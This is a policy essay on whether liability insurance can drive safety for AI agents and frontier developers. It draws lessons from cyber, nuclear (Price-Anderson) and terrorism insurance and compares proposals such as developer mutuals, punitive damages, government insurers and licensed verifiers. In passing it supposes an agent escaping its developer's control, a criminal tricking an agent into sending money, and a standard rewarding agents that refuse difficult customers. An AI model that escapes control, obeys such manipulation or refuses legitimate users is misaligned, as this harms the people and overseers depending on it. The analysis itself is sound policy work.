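*Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), by the broker Marsh McLennan, compared clients' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Companies that had "hardened" their systems, for example by switching off features they didn't need, were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. Multi-factor authentication, the control insurers had pushed hardest, made an incident only 1.4 times less likely. It helped mainly when a company used it everywhere.

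These are correlations, and a company that hardens its systems probably does other sensible things. The result for multi-factor authentication may also be too low because, once insurers require it of nearly everyone, the few companies without it are an unusual comparison group. Still, the study suggests that questionnaires contain useful information and that insurers had not been asking for the most useful precautions.

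Insurance may also have made some losses worse. Meurs and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Economics*, examined nearly 500 attacks known to the Dutch police or an incident response company. Among victims who paid a ransom, those with insurance paid 2.8 times as much as those without, though insured victims were no more likely to pay. Victims with usable backups were far less likely to pay. Insurers could therefore reduce ransom payments by requiring backups, but could increase them by covering the ransom. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers struggle with crime partly because cover changes the behaviour of attackers as well as customers.

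A questionnaire also depends on accurate answers. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics company that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had said that it used multi-factor authentication, but Travelers found that it did so only for its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Ben-Shahar and Logue defend such checks after a claim as cheaper than inspecting everyone, though this one protected Travelers without preventing the attack.

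Of the three histories, cyber insurance best supports Abraham and Schwarcz's argument. Insurers competed on price while claims were low, and tightened their conditions together only after large losses. Each also kept its claims data private for years. In 2021, after the worst of the damage, a group of large insurers set up CyberAcuView to share data. Even good data would have gone out of date quickly because criminals, unlike electrical hazards, adapt when defences improve.

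### What to check for AI agents

Baker and Swedloff list seven ways liability insurers influence safety, including pricing, contract terms, research and work with public regulators. In these histories, insurers did best when they combined research with the help of a body that could enforce the result, such as a city's building inspectors or a medical society, and worst when they relied on an application form. Five conditions separate the better cases from the worse, and each can be checked for AI agents.

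| Condition | What to look for with AI agents |
|---|---|
| Insurers share data or the cost of research | Several competing insurers send claims and near misses to one database, and outsiders can study it |
| Someone other than the customer verifies the precautions | Insurers read logs or run tests before a loss, and don't rely only on a questionnaire |
| Rivals cannot waive the standard | Most insurers, large clients or the law require the same one, and a fair number of agents fail it |
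| Checks continue after approval | An independent tester examines each major update before or soon after release |
| Somebody counts the harm against the work done | Researchers can compare harm per 1,000 tasks for certified and uncertified agents |

Even the admired cases met the last condition poorly. UL had no count of fires per appliance, and the Closed Claims Project had no count of anaesthetics given. Records for AI agents could be better, since software can log every task, but only if deployers let someone outside the company see the totals.

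The asbestos case shows a risk in the third condition. When every insurer and city requires the same standard, a mistake in it spreads everywhere. A standard for AI agents designed only to prevent insured losses could have the same kind of flaw. For instance, it might reward an agent that avoids lawsuits by refusing to help difficult customers. Someone who does not pay the claims should therefore have a say in what the standard measures.

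Insurers' standards will probably work better against AI agents' ordinary errors than against attacks on them. An agent that misreads a tax rule is like an electrical switch that overheats. Nobody is trying to make it fail, so a good test should stay useful until the agent or its work changes. An agent that a criminal tricks into sending money is closer to the ransomware problem, because someone is trying to make it fail. An insurer that recorded the two kinds of claim separately could see whether its standard was reducing one but not the other.

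An insurer could also learn whether a precaution works by introducing it gradually. Suppose an insurer with 4,000 customers wanted every agent to get human approval for payments above $10,000. It could require this of a random half at their next renewal and of the rest a year later, keeping the price and cover the same for both. If 80 of the 2,000 customers without the rule had a claim that year, and 40 of the 2,000 with it did, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance. Cyber insurers could have run such a test with multi-factor authentication in 2021. They instead required it of nearly all customers at once, which may have been prudent but left few customers without it for comparison.

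## Nuclear power and the losses private insurers will not carry

Insurers could learn about bad wiring and ransomware by paying claims because no single claim was likely to ruin them, but a nuclear accident might have. In the 1950s, American utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not cover the whole risk. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires reactor owners to buy insurance and limits their liability for an accident. Several proposals for insuring AI borrow from the act.

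### How Price-Anderson divides a loss

The owner of a reactor site must carry $500 million of liability cover. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, and they pay nothing towards this until an accident happens. The amounts below come from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service (2025). (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors.)

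| Part of the loss | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First $500 million | The site's insurer | $500 million |
| Next $15.0 billion | Owners of all 95 reactors | $158 million per reactor |
| Surcharge of up to 5% | The same owners | $7.9 million per reactor, about $750 million in all |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress votes relief | No set amount |

Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for Congress, that private insurers could offer only $60 million of coverage in 1957, so the government promised another $500 million. The shared pool gradually replaced that promise, and since 1982 large reactors have had almost no federal guarantee. According to Trout, private insurers offer little more today than they did in 1957, after adjusting for inflation.

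Claims from the worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, never drew on the shared pool. Insurers advanced living costs to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in total, including $29 million in expenses. Cleaning up the plant cost about $973 million more, and the NRC afterwards required owners to insure against cleanup costs too.

The Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 did more than $200 billion of damage. The whole American scheme would cover about 8% of that. Arceneaux and colleagues think such an accident is unlikely in the United States, but the cap still means owners don't pay for the risk above it. If a reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a $200 billion accident (an invented probability), the expected loss above the cap would be about $1.8 million a year, compared with an average premium of $1.1 million for a site with one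 reactor.

The shared pool also charges careful owners as much as careless ones. After a $10 billion accident, owners would pay $100 million for each of their reactors, whether or not it was the one that failed. An owner whose only reactor caused the accident would therefore pay about 1% of the excess. But every owner has a reason to worry about the other 94 reactors, and the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect them.

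### What the insurers inspect and what the NRC decides

American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers who inspect reactors, recommend changes and help investigate claims. Trout reports that their findings produce an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a site's premium and correlates with the NRC's own reports. This correlation is some evidence that insurers can tell a well-run plant from a poorly run one. But American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* explains that its engineers keep in touch with the NRC to avoid duplicating work, so the insurer's judgments and the NRC's are not independent.

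The NRC decides whether a reactor may operate. Its staff spend thousands of hours a year inspecting even high-performing reactors, according to GlobalSpec. After the Callaway reactor in Missouri had three unplanned shutdowns, the NRC moved it into a category that brings extra inspections. An insurer could have added a surcharge, but on a premium of about $1 million, that would have been a minor expense for a power company. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees* lists the NRC's annual fee for an operating reactor as $5.55 million for fiscal 2026, about five times the average premium for a one-reactor site.

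Insurance added a second inspector for nuclear reactors without replacing the regulator. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, presents the nuclear scheme as a model for AI but does not claim that insurance can fully replace regulation.

Insurers may have judged the frequency of serious reactor accidents better than the government did. Trout describes a 1981 study that inferred from their premiums a rate of one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years. A 1975 report for the government had estimated one in 20,000, and a 1992 review of actual events gave a rate closer to the insurers'. This is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because premiums include loading, which makes the implied risk too high, and by 1981 the insurers had seen Three Mile Island.

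### When terrorism cover disappeared

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them about $32.5 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the premium per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Many bank loans required borrowers to be insured, so the loss of cover halted major construction projects and grounded commercial aircraft, according to Trout and colleagues.

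The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 required insurers to offer terrorism cover again. In return, the government promised to pay most of the largest losses and charged insurers no premium. Trout and colleagues call this a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it created moral hazard. An insurer with a free guarantee gains less from persuading a customer to make a building safer.

AI cover could disappear in much the same way, because much of it is silent, meaning that policies neither explicitly include nor exclude AI risks. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers exclude AI catastrophes now, so that businesses learn they are uninsured before a disaster happens.

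### A $10 billion firm and a $100 billion loss

An extreme AI loss could exceed both what insurers will cover and what the developer owns. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million a year, and it will not pay $1 billion a year for full cover.

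Suppose that $200 million a year of extra testing would halve the chance of disaster. The testing would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so it is well worth doing, but it would save the uninsured firm only $50 million. The next table shows how the saving changes if the law makes the firm buy cover, assuming that the insurer prices the risk perfectly and adds no loading.

| Compulsory cover | Insurer and firm together can pay | Yearly saving from the testing |
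|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $50 million |
| $2 billion | $12 billion | $60 million |
| $20 billion | $30 billion | $150 million |
| $30 billion | $40 billion | $200 million |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | $500 million |

The firm breaks even on the testing only when it must carry $30 billion of cover. Trout estimates that no company can assemble more than about $20 billion from private insurers. So even the largest mandate the market could satisfy, with perfect pricing, would fail to bring about the testing in this example. (It would bring about any equally effective precaution that cost less than $150 million.)

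In 2025 Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could each survive an unexpected $20 billion liability, but that smaller AI companies probably could not. AI developers seem to hold far less insurance than that. The think tank paper *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (CSIS, 2026) reports that OpenAI's cover is capped at roughly $300 million.

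### No claims record, and sometimes no claimant

Insurers also have no claims from AI catastrophes to base a price on. After talking to some insurers, Trout expected them to charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, and few to sell much more than $500 million. Nuclear cover costs about 0.2% of the limit. At 8%, an insurer would break even if it paid the whole limit about once every twelve years. Most of that price would presumably be loading for uncertainty, which a developer could do little to reduce by being careful.

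Trout's case studies suggest that insurers cope better with dangers they have thought about. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through Covid-19 fairly well, while insurers that covered lost business income had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Nobody knows whether an AI catastrophe would be one that insurers had foreseen.

Some victims could never claim compensation, so premiums would not include their losses. A person who sues must usually show who caused the harm and how, which is difficult if an AI system gave an attacker part of the help he needed, or did a little damage to each of several million people. A large enough disaster might also leave no solvent insurer or working court.

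### Five proposals

Several proposals for AI insurance aim to make developers take account of losses this large. They differ in who decides what counts as safe and who pays when the money runs out.

| Proposal | Who sets the safety standard | Who bears losses beyond the cover |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance through a mutual that developers own | The mutual's engineers, for dangers that lawmakers name | Victims or taxpayers |
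| Punitive damages for near misses | Judges and juries, after the event | Victims or taxpayers |
| Government insurer | Officials who write a survey and experts who answer it | Taxpayers |
| Catastrophe bonds | Nobody, since investors only set a price | Victims or taxpayers |
| Licensed verifiers and a staged backstop | Government sets goals, and private verifiers set the tests | Other developers, then taxpayers |

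Trout's mandate would apply only to the few companies building the most capable models. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover for dangers such as biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure, from a highly rated insurer that it did not wholly own. Since the ordinary market would probably not sell this cover, the government would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they failed to, it would force insurers to create a pool like American Nuclear Insurers. Trout thinks a broad mandate of about $100 million per firm would achieve much less, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the richest companies would insure themselves.

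In a mutual with five equal members, a member that caused a $2 billion loss would bear $400 million of it, a much larger share than a reactor owner bears. The other four would have good reason to inspect its work. But all five might prefer standards that are cheap to meet. Trout concedes that where courts judge negligence by what the industry normally does, a monopoly insurer may not want higher standards, since they would expose its members to more claims. Strict liability would remove that motive, but the mutual would still cover only 2% of a $100 billion loss.

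*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) summarises a proposal by Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, for courts to award punitive damages for smaller harms that are linked to uninsurable ones, so that developers pay while they still can. Suppose an agent escapes its developer's control and does $10 million of damage, and a court finds that it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $100 billion. The extra damages would be $100 million, which a $10 billion firm could pay without any subsidy.

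Trout objects that this use of punitive damages might be unconstitutional, that the right warning signs may be hard to identify, and that courts would estimate the odds badly. If one jury put the chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, the first would award $1 billion in extra damages and the second $10 million. A developer might then decide that spending on lawyers was a safer investment than spending on safeguards. (An insurer would have to guess at the same odds, so this is partly an objection to any scheme that prices extreme risk.) Developers would also have a reason to hide near misses, and if a catastrophe came without warning, there would be no earlier incident for a court to punish.

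In the same paper, Trout proposed that the government insure developers. A developer would pay a fee for each large training run, based on a regular survey that asks experts how likely various disasters are. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would pay respondents more for answers that were more common than respondents had predicted, which in theory rewards honesty. The fees would help fund safety research, with larger public top-ups for projects that several developers supported. Under the usual formula, a project would receive $16 million in total if four developers each gave $1 million, but it would get no top-up if a single developer gave $4 million.

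The fee could easily be wrong. A 1% chance of a $100 billion loss would justify a fee of $1 billion, while a 0.1% chance would justify only $100 million, and no claims record would show which estimate was right. A fee set too low would be a hidden subsidy. Trout criticises the old federal guarantee for reactors because its fee depended on a plant's power output, which gave owners no reason to run the plant more carefully. An AI fee based only on computing power would have the same defect, so the survey would also have to distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

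Catastrophe bonds need no subsidy, because investors put up all the money in advance. This makes them expensive, and Trout and colleagues estimate that the bonds make up about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market. A bond's price could in principle show how dangerous investors think a developer is, but investors know far less about the developer's models than the developer does. If the price didn't reflect the developer's safety work, the bond would create the same moral hazard as a flat-priced policy.

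Under the CSIS plan, the government would first collect reports of AI incidents and license independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI systems against measurable standards. Congress would prepare a backstop modelled on Price-Anderson but phase it in only once there were loss data to determine its size. Trout and colleagues sketch a version in which private insurance would pay about the first $500 million and an industry pool would pay the next tens of billions.

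As CSIS argues, the government would pay nothing for a backstop if AI losses never grew large enough to trigger it, but taxpayers would still bear the risk. If a developer had a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that would cost the government $50 billion, taxpayers would carry an expected loss of $500 million a year. Unless the developer paid for the guarantee, it would have little reason to reduce that risk. Congress would also have to define the trigger carefully. The drug company Merck and its insurers argued until January 2024 over whether a 2017 cyber attack counted as an act of war, with about $1.4 billion at stake.

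Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, a conflict of interest like the one critics see in AIUC-1. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public licence, and that the state bills bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules address the most obvious conflicts, but a strict verifier could still lose customers to a lenient one. Fathom, the non-profit that devised the verifier model, paid for the CSIS paper.

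### Where the bills stood

None of the American laws and bills that CSIS describes would require developers to insure against catastrophe. They mostly create inspectors whom insurers could later rely on. The table shows their status as of about August 2026.

| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-100 | Signed June 2, 2026; pilot starts July 2027 | Licenses up to five verifiers; taking part is voluntary, and verification counts as evidence in lawsuits |
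| Ohio, House Bill 628 | In committee | Presumes that a developer is not liable for harms within the verified category |
| California, Senate Bill 813 | Before the legislature | Gives certified systems protection from liability |
| Illinois and New York laws | Enacted | Require the leading developers to obtain outside audits, but do not license the auditors |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft, June 4, 2026 | Makes large developers hire a licensed verifier, with checks every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |

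The federal draft would also override state laws on developing AI models for three years.

The legal rewards in the state measures could distort insurance prices, much as Doctronic's cap on damages could. If Ohio's presumption defeated eight of every ten claims, insurers would pay 80% less even if verification had prevented no injuries. Connecticut's approach is less likely to distort prices if courts treat verification as one piece of evidence among several.

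California could link verification to insurance without a new law, because its elected insurance commissioner could encourage insurers to charge less for certified systems or to restore cover they had excluded. CSIS thinks this would create more demand for verification than any audit requirement now pending.

### When the loss cannot be undone

Most of these proposals make developers pay for risk and then let them decide whether to take it. This works reasonably well when money can repair the harm and claims soon show that a price is wrong. It is much more dangerous when the first loss could be irreparable, because the price could not be corrected in time. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $5 billion a year and had a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing $10 trillion of permanent harm. The correct charge would be $10 billion a year, and the developer would keep the model off the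 market. If the estimated probability were fifty times too low, the charge would be $200 million and the developer would release the model. The two estimates of reactor accidents also differed by a factor of fifty.

A regulator could rely on the same bad estimate, but it does not have to price the disaster. It can refuse permission until the developer shows that a particular safeguard works, and it can demand a margin for error. The NRC licenses reactors this way, and the owner of an unsafe reactor cannot keep it running by paying a higher premium.

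There are serious arguments against relying on direct rules alone. Trout points out that most of the expertise is inside AI companies, so a government agency would struggle with the same unknowns as an insurer. CSIS adds that comprehensive federal rules have often been out of date by the time Congress passed them. Trout also expects that preventing insurable catastrophes would help prevent worse ones with similar causes. That is plausible for dangers such as model theft, where the same security protects against small and large losses, but less convincing for dangers that appear only in much more capable systems, because the insurer would have no smaller losses to learn from.

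Trout acknowledges that insurance could also weaken the regulator if private inspection worked so well that governments never built their own expertise. A mutual that hired many of the available specialists would make this worse. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by requiring the mutual to share its inspection findings with a public agency and letting that agency decide whether a developer may train or release a model.
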